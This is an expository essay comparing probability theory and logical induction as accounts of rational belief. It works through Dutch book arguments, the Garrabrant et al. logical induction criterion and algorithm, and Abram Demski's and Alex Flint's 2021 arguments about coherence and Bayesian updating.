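# Probability theory and logical induction as accounts of rational belief: Abram Demski and Alex Flint

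## The 2021 essays and the standard set by probability theory

Probability theory and logical induction are two mathematical accounts of rational belief. Both use credences, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly a reasoner believes a claim, but they differ on which credences are reasonable. Probability theory grew out of the letters that Fermat and Pascal exchanged about games of chance in the seventeenth century, and Andrei Kolmogorov gave it its standard axioms in 1933. It requires a reasoner's credences to be consistent with one another at every moment. Logical induction, which dates from a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, requires that no efficient betting strategy can gain without limit from a reasoner's credences as they develop over time.

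The two accounts differ over claims that calculation alone would settle. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Yuan (2016) points out that nobody has the computing resources to work out the googolth (10^100th) decimal digit of pi, and that most people would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so anyone who accepts the definition lacks only the time to calculate it. Every actual reasoner is in this position about many claims, because it is an embedded agent, part of the world it reasons about and limited in computing power.

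Alex Flint and Abram Demski both published essays in April 2021 on what this means for the theory of belief. Flint, an independent researcher who approaches the subject as a software engineer, wrote "Probability theory and logical induction as lenses". He had given a talk on 18 April, and in its announcement, *Alex Flint on "A software engineer's perspective on logical induction"*, he described it as an attempt to re-explain logical induction "as a practical alternative to probability". A long guide for software engineers followed in December 2022. Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where logical induction originated, wrote *Reflective Bayesianism*. It is part of a series he collected as *Implications of Logical Induction*, and the index page *Logical Induction* on the forum LessWrong lists essays he wrote on the subject from February 2018 to November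 2025. The two mainly object to different things, Demski to a rule about how beliefs must change and Flint to the habit of treating probability theory as the final account of what it is to have beliefs.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

The word "probability" covers several things, among them the support that evidence lends to a claim, the tendency of a radium atom to decay, and a person's degree of confidence. Credences are degrees of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a version of the axioms that applies directly to sentences:

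- P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
- P(T) = 1 whenever T is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are logically incompatible.

A reasoner is coherent when all the credences it holds at one time satisfy these laws. The laws permit many different sets of credences. One coherent reasoner may have a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow and another 0.9, provided the first has 0.7 in no rain and the second has 0.1.

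The best-known defence of obeying the laws of probability, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats credences as prices. A reasoner whose credence in a claim is 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own credences but together lose the reasoner money whatever is true.

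Suppose a playing card lies face down, and a reasoner prices shares in two sentences, "the card is red" at $0.80 and "the card is black" at $0.25. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A bettor sells the reasoner one share in each for a total of $1.05. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 5 cents whatever the card's color. If the prices had been $0.70 and $0.25, the bettor would have bought both shares for 95 cents, collected $1, and again made 5 cents. Only prices that add up to exactly $1 prevent a guaranteed profit. The reasoner's prices are flawed even if nobody bets, because the two shares together are always worth $1 and the reasoner values them at $1.05.

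Coherence is also enough to protect a reasoner from a guaranteed loss. If its credences are coherent, any set of bets it regards as fair has an average payoff of zero, weighted by its credence in each outcome. The payoffs therefore cannot be negative in every outcome.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the same laws without betting, from three desiderata for degrees of plausibility. The first is that real numbers represent them. The second is that they qualitatively match common sense, which Jaynes spelled out as a set of inequalities. For example, if new information makes A more plausible and doesn't change the plausibility of B given A, then "A and B" must not become less plausible. The third is that all valid ways of reaching a conclusion must give the same number. Jaynes showed that the only rules that satisfy these desiderata are the sum rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and the product rule,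 P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B). Flint regards the two defences as the same message with a different emphasis, since credences meet the desiderata if and only if they escape Dutch books.

These laws govern credences at a single time. The usual rule for changing credences is Bayesian updating. A reasoner who observes E replaces its credence in A with its earlier credence in A conditional on E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). For example, the credence that a fair die landed on 1 is 1/6, and learning that it landed on an odd number raises this to (1/6) ÷ (1/2), or 1/3. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski calls a reasoner who follows both the laws and this rule a "simple Bayesian".

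### Why no machine can meet the norm in general

Because of the axiom about logical truths, coherence requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. A reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must give credence 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and credence 0 to every sentence that contradicts the axioms. Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong a condition to capture uncertainty about the digits of pi. "The googolth digit is 3" either follows from arithmetic or contradicts it, so the only coherent credences in it are 1 and 0. A credence of 1/10 seems sensible but is incoherent in both cases.

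In principle, then, someone could make a Dutch book against the person who says 1/10. The trick with the playing card would not work, because the ten credences of 1/10, one for each digit, add up to 1. But a bettor who had calculated the digit could buy a share in the right answer for 10 cents and be certain of collecting a dollar. Without that calculation, the bettor would not know which share to buy. Under the classical definition, a set of bets counts as a Dutch book no matter how hard it is to find. Logical induction changes this part of the definition.

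One also cannot simply assign credence 1/2 to an unknown mathematical fact and otherwise reason as before. LessWrong's reference entry *Logical Uncertainty* describes a reasoner who gives credence 1/2 to the googolth digit of pi being odd and wants to value a bet on it. One of the two possibilities, odd or even, contradicts arithmetic. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the bet pays $1 billion. The reasoner therefore gives credence 1/2 to a case where it wins $1 billion, and ought to pay up to $500 million for the bet.

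Bayesian updating runs into the same difficulty. The philosopher David Corfield, replying to Yuan, describes someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend then mentions that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this check. Suppose the person's credence that the formula is wrong but passes anyway is 0.1. Bayesian updating then gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, which seems a good account of how a mathematician's confidence grows. But a coherent reasoner could not update this way. Whether the formula is right and whether it passes the check are both matters of logic, so a coherent reasoner would have had credence 0 or 1 in each from the beginning and would have learned nothing from the friend's remark. More generally, Yuan observes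 that this kind of updating does not describe people whose beliefs about mathematics change only because they have thought for longer.

So far, a machine with enough time could still achieve coherence. A program can compute any digit of pi. For a short list of simple sentences and their combinations with "and", "or" and "not", a truth table shows what follows from what, though the table doubles in length with each new simple sentence. But no amount of time is enough once the language can describe arithmetic, and with it the behaviour of computer programs. The argument for this has four steps.

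1. Suppose that some program computes coherent credences, as accurately as anyone likes, for every sentence of such a language, on behalf of a reasoner who accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic.
2. All provable sentences then have credence 1 and all refutable ones credence 0. Compute each credence to within 1/4, answer "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" if it is not, and the outcome is a program S that always answers, with "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. Sentences that are neither may get either answer.
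3. Now write a program D that applies S to the sentence "D prints 0". (A program can refer to its own text; the technique is standard.) If the answer is "yes", D prints 1 and stops. If the answer is "no", D prints 0 and stops.
4. In the first case, the record of D's run amounts to a proof that D does not print 0, so S has answered "yes" to a refutable sentence. In the second case the record proves that D does print 0, so S has answered "no" to a provable one. S fails either way, and the program of step 1 cannot exist.

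Flint makes the point using the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. One can set up the logical relations among sentences so that applying the sum and product rules would require solving this problem. Faster hardware makes no difference to either argument.

### Probability theory as a lens

Flint begins his own argument by noting that each defence of probability theory is a conditional. If your credences obey the rules, you avoid Dutch books, on the betting defence, or satisfy Jaynes's desiderata, on the other. One can also read the conditional in reverse, so that anyone who wants the benefits must obey the rules. Neither reading describes how any actual machine arrives at its beliefs.

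Flint's next premise is the impossibility just described. Machines that hold graded beliefs exist, and no machine can be coherent in general, so holding graded beliefs must be different from having a coherent set of probabilities. He compares probability theory to a lens, separate from the machines themselves, through which we can see machines that hold beliefs, understand them better and build better ones.

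Flint's remaining premise is that people who have used one theory for years find it hard to tell the theory from its subject. He gives himself as an example. After reading Jaynes, he thought the question of how to quantify uncertainty was settled, and he saw hardly any difference between probability theory and the everyday fact of having beliefs. A second theory of the same subject makes the difference easier to see. It may capture features that the first one misses, and even if it doesn't, having an alternative helps people recognize the first as a theory. Logical induction can serve as the second theory because its results have the same conditional form as those of probability theory, but with different rules and benefits. The benefits are weaker and concern how credences change over time, but a program can actually follow the rules. Flint objects only to treating probability theory as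 the final answer, not to the theory itself.

He cares about this because people who engineer safety-critical systems, including AI systems, need theories which guarantee that a system built in a certain way will have certain properties. They can then judge whether they want those properties and can accept the constraints of building the system that way.

The impossibility result is a stronger premise than the point about visibility. If embedded agents can have reasonable beliefs but cannot be coherent over a rich language, then coherence cannot be what makes their beliefs reasonable. The point about visibility gives no reason to accept the standard that logical induction sets, because any second theory, even a bad one, would remind people that they were using a theory.

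A defender of the classical view will probably reply that coherence can remain the ideal while machines approximate it. Flint agrees that people use probability theory this way. In statistical learning they can rarely apply the sum and product rules exactly, so they use approximation algorithms. But he argues, most fully in the 2022 guide, that the subject then splits into two theories. One specifies what to compute, and the other, which differs for each algorithm, describes how the approximation behaves. There are few strong guarantees about the two together over a long run of observations with finite computing power. Logical induction covers both what to compute and how to compute it.

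Flint could perhaps press this further with the example of the digits of pi. Of the ten sentences about the googolth digit, the ideal gives credence 1 to one and 0 to the other nine. A reasoner who gives 0 to all ten matches the ideal on nine of them, while a reasoner who gives 1/10 to each matches it on none. Yet the first reasoner would give away ten shares, one of which is certain to pay $1. If distance from the ideal is measured by adding up squared differences, the second reasoner is closer, at a distance of 0.9 rather than 1. "Be as nearly coherent as you can" is therefore incomplete advice until someone chooses a measure of nearness and defends the choice. A program whose credences stayed within 1/4 of a coherent assignment on every sentence could also be used to construct S, so no such program exists. A program can be guaranteed to come close on some sentences, or to come close eventually,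 but not to be close on every sentence at a given time.

The reply has some force against Flint's own alternative. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for logical induction is computable but, as Flint acknowledges, far too slow to use, so anyone applying it would also have to approximate it, with equally few guarantees about the result. But the algorithm itself fully meets the standard for logical induction, so defenders of coherence as the ideal have to explain why a standard that no embedded agent could ever meet should take precedence over one that a program can meet.

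## The standard set by logical induction

A program can meet the standard for logical induction because that standard is more permissive than coherence. Coherence rules out every guaranteed loss, whereas the logical induction criterion rules out only losses that grow without limit, and only when an efficient program could find the bets that cause them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives the definitions behind the criterion.

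### Traders and exploitation

In this setting, beliefs change from day to day. A deductive process, such as a theorem prover, keeps a finite list of sentences it has shown to be true, which it can add to each day but never removes from. In the paper's main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

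The reasoner can consult this list, but each day it also writes down credences in sentences not on the list. As in the betting defence of probability theory, these credences act as prices for $1 shares, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that day's prices.

A trader is a program that bets against these prices. Its running time on day n must be polynomial in n, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Each day the trader outputs an order, which lists some sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares to buy or sell in each. The formulas can use any prices up to and including that day's, but they must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price never makes the order jump. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A", which is true in exactly the same cases. If the prices are $0.50 and $0.60, the trader buys a tenth of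 a share in A and sells a tenth of a share in "not not A", making 1 cent whether or not A is true.

Traders often hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so the definition needs a way to value these shares. It uses the plausible worlds for that day, which are all the ways of labelling sentences true or false that respect "and", "or" and "not" and make everything on the deductive process's list true. In each of these worlds, a trader's holdings are worth the cash it has received minus the cash it has spent, plus $1 for every share it owns in a true sentence and minus $1 for every such share it has sold. Plausible worlds do not have to respect arithmetic. Early on, there may be one in which the googolth digit of pi is both 3 and 7, and it remains plausible until something on the list rules it out.

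A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner's credences, and a logical inductor is any sequence of credences that meets it.

Suppose a program can quickly list an endless series of provable sentences, and the reasoner prices each one at $0.90 until its proof appears. A trader buys one share in the first sentence, waits for the proof, and then buys a share in the next. Each share pays $1 once its sentence is proved. The trader never risks more than $0.90, and after 100 proofs it is $10 ahead. Since the series never ends, the trader's gains have no limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

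The trader has to wait for each proof because otherwise its possible losses might have no limit either. Suppose it bought a share in a new sentence every day but only one proof arrived every ten days. After 1,000 days it would have made $10 on the 100 proved sentences and have $810 at stake on the other 900. If there were always a plausible world in which all the unproved sentences were false, its worst-case worth would keep falling, and its trading would not count as exploitation.

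A trader can also succeed without owning a share in a provable sentence. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares in A at $0.20 and ten in B at $0.30, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner offered these prices forever, the trader could exploit it.

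A single Dutch book does not count as exploitation under logical induction. The reasoner who gave away 5 cents on the playing card was incoherent but could still be a logical inductor, even after similar mistakes on a million other days, as long as no efficient trader could keep profiting forever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter version of the 2016 paper. It connects this idea to the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells, who had called for weaker versions of the ban on Dutch books.

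### What follows over a whole history of belief

The proofs of most theorems in *Logical Induction* show that some efficient trader could exploit the credences if they lacked a certain property.

The credence in each sentence converges to a limit (Theorem 4.1.1). If a price kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60 forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents a share each time. The limits are coherent (Theorem 4.1.2), with credence 1 in every provable sentence and 0 in every refutable one. If the price of a theorem settled at $0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share a day, making 5 cents on each.

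Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, and by Theorem 4.6.2 the limiting credence in such a sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. A trader could spend 50 cents on one share when the price falls below $0.50, 25 cents on another when it falls below $0.25, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If the price sank towards zero, the trader would accumulate shares without limit, and because the sentence is never refuted, there would always be a plausible world in which each share pays $1. This would count as exploitation even though the trader may never collect any money, because the definition only requires that its possible gains have no limit.

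Some claims of the form "every number has property F" cannot be proved, even though each of their instances can. A logical inductor never becomes certain of such a claim, however many instances it sees. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner should approach certainty in these cases, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

Convergence and coherence in the limit don't show that a logical inductor is any quicker than its deductive process. A reasoner who gave every sentence credence 0 until its proof appeared, and 1 from then on, would also end up certain of every theorem. Theorem 4.2.1, known as provability induction, is about speed. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, a logical inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. This is a general form of the 90-cent example. For instance, a very slow program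 might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for each input by running the program, which might take centuries. A logical inductor nevertheless comes to expect one of these three outputs for input n by day n. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

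Theorem 4.5.1 is a similar result for groups of sentences in which exactly one sentence is true, such as the ten possible values of a digit. The reasoner's credences on day n in the sentences of the nth group have a total that approaches 1 as n grows, even if finding out which sentence is true will take far longer than n days.

If a reasoner is calibrated, about 80% of the sentences to which it gives credence 0.8 are true. By Theorem 4.3.3, if a logical inductor gives credence close to 0.8 to infinitely many sentences in a series, and the proportion of those sentences that are true settles down, it settles close to 0.8. The proportion may not settle down. Suppose that the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of pi. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is sensible. But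 if the fourth cluster is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the fifth is then false, the proportion drops to 10% or less. When the proportion keeps swinging, the theorem guarantees only that it comes back close to the reasoner's credence infinitely often.

A reasoner could achieve calibration by cheating. If too few of its 0.8 predictions were coming true, it could give credence 0.8 to some sentences it was sure were true. Theorem 4.3.6 rules out more than miscalibration. It applies to any efficient rule for picking infinitely many sentences from a series, including rules that depend continuously on the prices. If the reasoner's average error on those sentences converges, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, it converges to zero. Theorem 4.3.8 guarantees that this average converges to zero when feedback is good, meaning that an efficient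 program can work out how the earlier sentences turned out before the reasoner has to price the next one.

The paper lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and logical inductors have 12 of them. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to secure only two, that a program can calculate the credences and that nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice, but the other ten follow from it. This is good evidence that the criterion captures part of what makes belief reasonable, much as the many sensible rules that follow from avoiding Dutch books support the laws of probability.

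But all of these theorems are about a whole history of belief, and none constrains the credences on a single day. Even provability induction, which compares the nth sentence with the nth day, gives no date by which the credences must be accurate. Theorem 4.6.1 implies that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its credences on day 23 are changed to zero. The same is true for any finite number of days, because a trader's orders on those days are finite and so are its profits from them.

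This is a serious gap in a theory meant for embedded agents, which hold beliefs on only finitely many days. Any finite record of credences, however foolish, is the beginning of some logical inductor, so no such record could show that a reasoner had violated the criterion. The criterion can still distinguish between methods, since a method determines the credences on every future day. But a method that meets it could produce nonsense for the first billion days. Ruling this out would require useful bounds on how quickly the credences improve, and Garrabrant and his co-authors acknowledge that theirs are poor.

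### How a program can meet the criterion

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. Their algorithm sets each day's prices by working out in advance how traders would respond to them.

1. List every efficient trader. The algorithm pairs every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit and stops each program when its time runs out. On day n it considers only the first n traders on the list.
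2. Give the traders budgets. The algorithm scales down a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget in any plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader needs to risk, so there is a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
3. Add the copies together into one combined trader, multiplying the orders of the kth trader with a budget of $b by 1/2^(k+b). The copies can then lose at most $2 between them. If one copy has unlimited gains, they are still unlimited after this multiplication, so the combined trader exploits the reasoner whenever any efficient trader does.
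4. Find prices at which the combined trader's order for day n gains at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. Its gains over all days then stay below $1. It therefore does not exploit the reasoner, and neither does any efficient trader.

The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous rule turns any list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list of the same length, the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. The rule used here raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between $0 and $1. At prices that this rule leaves unchanged, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The theorem doesn't show how to find these prices, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until one comes close enough.

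If traders did not have to be continuous, suitable prices might not exist. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", with a new version each day. Suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader makes more than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the trader makes at least 50 cents. So the trader profits at any price. A continuous trader has to change gradually from buying to selling, perhaps between 49 and 51 cents, so there is a price at which it does neither. In effect, continuity limits how precisely traders can observe prices.

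This algorithm is too slow for any practical use. To test a list of prices, it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences involved, which means over a million combinations for 20 sentences. With prices in whole cents, those 20 sentences have more than 10^40 possible lists of prices, and the search has to become finer as the permitted gain halves each day. Garrabrant and his co-authors call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

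A cleverer algorithm could help only so much, because no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient program could calculate its prices and check whether each day's version of "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" was true. Provability induction would then require the price to approach $1 on days when it was below 50 cents and $0 on days when it was not, which is impossible. But the polynomial limit on traders is a choice. Garrabrant and his co-authors note that a stricter limit, such as a running time proportional to n², would allow faster inductors that notice fewer patterns.

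### Whether the criterion demands too much

The criterion is lenient about any single day, but it may be too demanding in the long run. The binary digits of pi look random, and nobody knows a shortcut for guessing the next one from those before it, so it seems that a sensible reasoner would have a credence of 1/2 in "the nth binary digit of pi is 1" until it had calculated the digit. But a program can calculate the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so it can also list the true sentence for each digit ("the nth digit is 1" or "the nth digit is 0"). By provability induction, a logical inductor's credence in the true sentence on day n must approach 1. The objection is that this standard is absurd for a reasoner with limited resources, who would have to learn an endless series of digits as though they formed a pattern.

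Theorem 4.4.2, on pseudorandom sequences, partly answers this objection. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p for a given logical inductor if the proportion of true sentences approaches p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even if the rule uses the inductor's prices. The inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. Sentences about the binary digits of pi do not qualify, because an efficient rule can calculate the digits and select only the true sentences. The paper's example uses decimal digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for n = 4 is far too long to write out. If no efficient rule can predict these digits, a logical inductor's credence that the nth of them is a 7 approaches 1/10, as common sense suggests.

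The criterion therefore leads to the credence that the objection recommends for digits that are out of reach. The objection already allows that a reasoner should become certain of digits within reach after calculating them, and an efficient program has had enough time by day n to calculate the nth digit. The abstract of *Logical Induction* may encourage the misunderstanding, since it illustrates the 1/10 result with the nth digit of pi, on the condition that late digits are difficult to predict, but they are not difficult to predict in the sense that the theorem requires.

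A narrower version of the objection still holds. A logical inductor has to keep up with every efficient calculation, whether or not anyone cares about the answer, while an embedded agent has to choose what to think about. Garrabrant and his co-authors concede that their algorithm does not make this choice. With a strict enough time limit, traders could not compute the nth digit of pi on day n, and 1/2 would again be an acceptable probability, but the limit would also weaken the other guarantees.

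A weaker form of the criterion grew out of a different puzzle. The limiting credences of a logical inductor are perfectly coherent, yet a reasoner that held them from the first day and never changed them would not be a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit it. The weaker criterion would accept this reasoner. But the two criteria appear to agree about general methods. According to a result due mostly to Sam Eisenstat, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. The criteria differ only over credences made to fit a particular deductive process, which amount to knowing in advance what it will prove. Only an informal description of the result is available, and the result may depend on further technical assumptions. If the result is correct, a method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process would still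 have to get the nth digit of pi right by day n.

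## Demski's case against Bayesian updating as the only rational change of belief

A logical inductor doesn't change its credences by Bayesian updating. It calculates its prices afresh each day, and they can change even when the deductive process has proved nothing relevant. Demski argues against the classical view that such changes are irrational, most fully in his August 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism*. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who began to develop the position in the 1950s for reasons unrelated to logical uncertainty.

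### The assumptions behind Bayesian updating

Demski calls the classical view "dogmatic probabilism" and breaks it into five assumptions:

1. Dynamic belief: a rational reasoner can have different credences at different times.
2. Static rationality: its credences at any one time are coherent.
3. Empiricism: only observations give it reason to change its credences.
4. Dogmatism of perception: once it observes something, it gives that claim credence 1.
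5. Rigidity: observing E leaves every credence conditional on E as it was.

When the reasoner observes E, its new credence in E is 1 by assumption 4, so coherence makes its new credence in any claim A equal to its new credence in A given E. By assumption 5, this is the same as its old credence in A given E, as Bayesian updating requires. Empiricism then rules out every other kind of change.

Jeffrey and Demski keep assumptions 1 and 2 and reject the other three as general requirements. A reasoner may still become certain of something and update in the Bayesian way, but it doesn't have to. They replace the rejected assumptions with a single requirement, that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner. Demski adds that a logical inductor need not satisfy assumption 2 either.

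### Uncertain evidence

Jeffrey was uncomfortable with giving any observation credence 1. Suppose a woman finds a scarf in a dim hallway. Her credence that it belongs to her sister is 0.9 if the scarf is red and 0.2 if it isn't. She looks at it and comes away 70% sure that it is red. Bayesian updating on the color would take her to 0.9 or to 0.2, and neither seems right. Jeffrey's rule takes a weighted average, where q is her new credence in E, "the scarf is red":

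P'(A) = P(A|E)q + P(A|not E)(1 − q) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

When q is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The rule drops assumption 4 but keeps rigidity, since the 0.9 and the 0.2 do not change.

A classical Bayesian will reply that her 70% credence must rest on something she is certain of, and that she should update on that instead. Demski writes this dispute as a dialogue in which Jeffrey keeps asking what the certain thing is. It can't be that she looked at a scarf, because she might be mistaken about that. It can't be the light that reached her retina either, because she knows almost nothing about it. The retina processes the signal before the brain receives it, the optic nerve adds noise, and there is no clear point at which an external signal becomes an observation. She may be certain that she had some experience, but this doesn't explain why her credence is 70%.

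One reader suggested in the comments that a machine could at least be certain that its inference algorithm had received a particular message. Demski answered that the machine would then need a model of everything that could have corrupted the message, and that the classical guarantees of good learning apply only if that model includes the truth. But he said he had not seen Jeffrey explain how to build a reasoner without a boundary between its observations and its other beliefs, so the suggestion remains a reasonable way to engineer a system.

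Jeffrey's rule is awkward in its own way because the order of the evidence matters. In Demski's example, a reasoner starts with 50% credence in each of two correlated claims, A and B. It raises its credence in B to 60%, then its credence in A to 60%.

| | Start | B raised to 60% | Then A raised to 60% | Instead, 3:2 evidence for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 36% | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| B only | 20% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
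| A only | 20% | 16% | 18.5% | 19% |
| Neither | 30% | 24% | 20% | 19% |

Raising B has already increased A to 52%, so the second step is a smaller change than the first, and B ends up with the higher probability. In the opposite order, A would end up higher.

Jeffrey's remedy, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl also recommended, is what Demski calls virtual evidence. The reasoner decides how strong the evidence is, rather than what its new credence should be. To update on B, it acts as if it had observed something 3/2 times as likely if B is true as if B is false. It multiplies its credences in the cases where B is true by 3 and the others by 2, then rescales them to add up to 100%. This takes B from 50% to 60%, as before. Applying evidence of the same strength for A then produces the last column of the table, where A and B have equal credence because the order of multiplication makes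 no difference.

Virtual evidence also helps combine the opinions of experts who can't fully explain them. Suppose you think the odds are 3:1 that an artefact comes from Earth rather than from ancient aliens. A metallurgist's tests favor Earth by 4:1, and an anthropologist's study of the style favors aliens by 2:1. If the two judgments are independent of each other and of your starting odds, you multiply all three ratios to get 6:1 for Earth.

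Any change of credence, except raising one from zero, can be written as virtual evidence if the reasoner divides the possibilities finely enough. This seems to support the classical Bayesian view, and a reader asked why the push itself could not count as an event on which to update. Demski agreed that it could. But the reasoner would then be choosing the likelihood ratios to fit the change, whereas in real Bayesian updating it calculates the change from the ratios. A logical inductor finds its new prices by a fixed-point calculation, and only afterwards could anyone write down the ratios that lead to them. Since updating on virtual evidence can describe almost any change, it gives no guidance about which change to make.

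### What the bettor is allowed to know

Demski calls a change that violates rigidity "fluid", and in his view such changes mostly come from thinking for longer. People can often plan how they would react to an observation, but someone who sees a surprising proof may not know what to believe until they have worked through it. Demski admits he can't imagine being very interested in Jeffrey's theory if not for logical uncertainty, and he is amazed that Jeffrey arrived at it without that motive.

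There is a well-known objection to fluid changes. David Lewis and Paul Teller developed a Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating itself, and William Talbott gives a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*. A reasoner has credence 1/5 in T and credence 1/2 in S given T. It will soon learn whether T is true, and if it is, the reasoner will move to 0.6 in S, not 0.5. A bettor makes two deals with it beforehand:

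- The bettor sells it a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if T is true.
- The bettor buys a $1 share in S from it for 50 cents, on the condition that the sale is void if T is false.

If T is false, the reasoner loses 2 cents on the ticket. If T is true, it gains 8 cents on the ticket, but the bettor then sells it a share in S at the new price of 60 cents. The reasoner had already sold a share for 50 cents, so it loses 10 cents on the two shares whether or not S is true. It therefore loses 2 cents overall whether T is true or false.

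Demski answers that the bettor has to know in advance how the reasoner will update. If the reasoner were going to move to 0.4, the bettor would have to sell the first share and buy the second, so a bettor who doesn't know which way the credence will move can't tell which side to take. If the bettor knows and the reasoner doesn't, the bettor profits from inside information, and that isn't evidence that the reasoner is irrational. On Demski's reading, the argument shows only that a reasoner who knows how it will update should plan to do so in the Bayesian way, or at least rigidly if its evidence is uncertain. The formal results fit this reading. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) describes Lewis's theorem as a result about agents who follow an update rule, and *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) likewise states the theorem for a rule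 defined on a list of possible pieces of evidence.

The classical Bayesian in Demski's dialogue reasonably replies that epistemology is supposed to offer guidance, and that any formula it offers is predictable and so has to be rigid. Demski's Jeffrey answers that epistemology can be useful without a formula, but that is little help to anyone designing a machine. Logical uncertainty gives a better answer, because even if a program completely determines what a machine will believe tomorrow, the machine may have no way to find out except by running the program until then.

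However, a bettor with a much bigger computer could find out sooner. A reader raised this in the comments and asked which bettors count. Demski replied that, leaving logical uncertainty aside, the bettor is allowed to know the reasoner's current credences but not its future ones or how the world will turn out, and the profit must be guaranteed. He conceded that this limit on the bettor's knowledge stops making sense once logical uncertainty matters, because future credences may be computable from present facts. For that case he relies on the logical induction criterion, which gives a definite answer but has a somewhat arbitrary time limit on traders.

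The same principle also threatens a requirement Jeffrey kept, that beliefs be fully coherent at every moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that if a "sure loss" has to be foreseeable, a reasoner can give positive credence to a necessary falsehood without facing one. So if knowing more logic counts as inside information, the Dutch book argument for giving every theorem credence 1 fails along with the one for Bayesian updating. Logical induction doesn't require full coherence at every moment, but a defender of Jeffrey's position needs some reason to treat the two arguments differently.

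One constraint on fluid changes is that a reasoner's credence today must equal the credence it expects, on average, to have tomorrow. Suppose that its credence in X is 0.5 but it expects an average of 0.6 tomorrow. A bettor sells it a certificate for 60 cents that will pay tomorrow's credence in dollars, and buys a share in X from it for 50 cents. Tomorrow the bettor sells the share back at that day's price, which covers the payment on the certificate, and keeps 10 cents. Another reader objected that this bettor also seemed to know how the reasoner would update. But the bettor only needs to know what the reasoner expects today, which is one of its current credences.

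This constraint doesn't determine which changes of belief to trust. Demski says a radical probabilist would trust the result of further thought but refuse a psychedelic pill that rewrote its beliefs. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski acknowledged that it didn't and said he was describing what he saw as their sensible interpretation.

A commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism* questioned whether the bets add anything, since one must decide what a reasoner could have known before saying which bettors are fair. Demski answered that the logical induction criterion came first and the algorithm soon afterwards, and that without the criterion the algorithm's good properties would be a disorganized list. Betting arguments can't determine which bettors are fair, as the commenter says, but once someone has chosen them, the arguments yield results, such as convergence, that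 are far from obvious from the choice.

### What a Bayesian would have to believe

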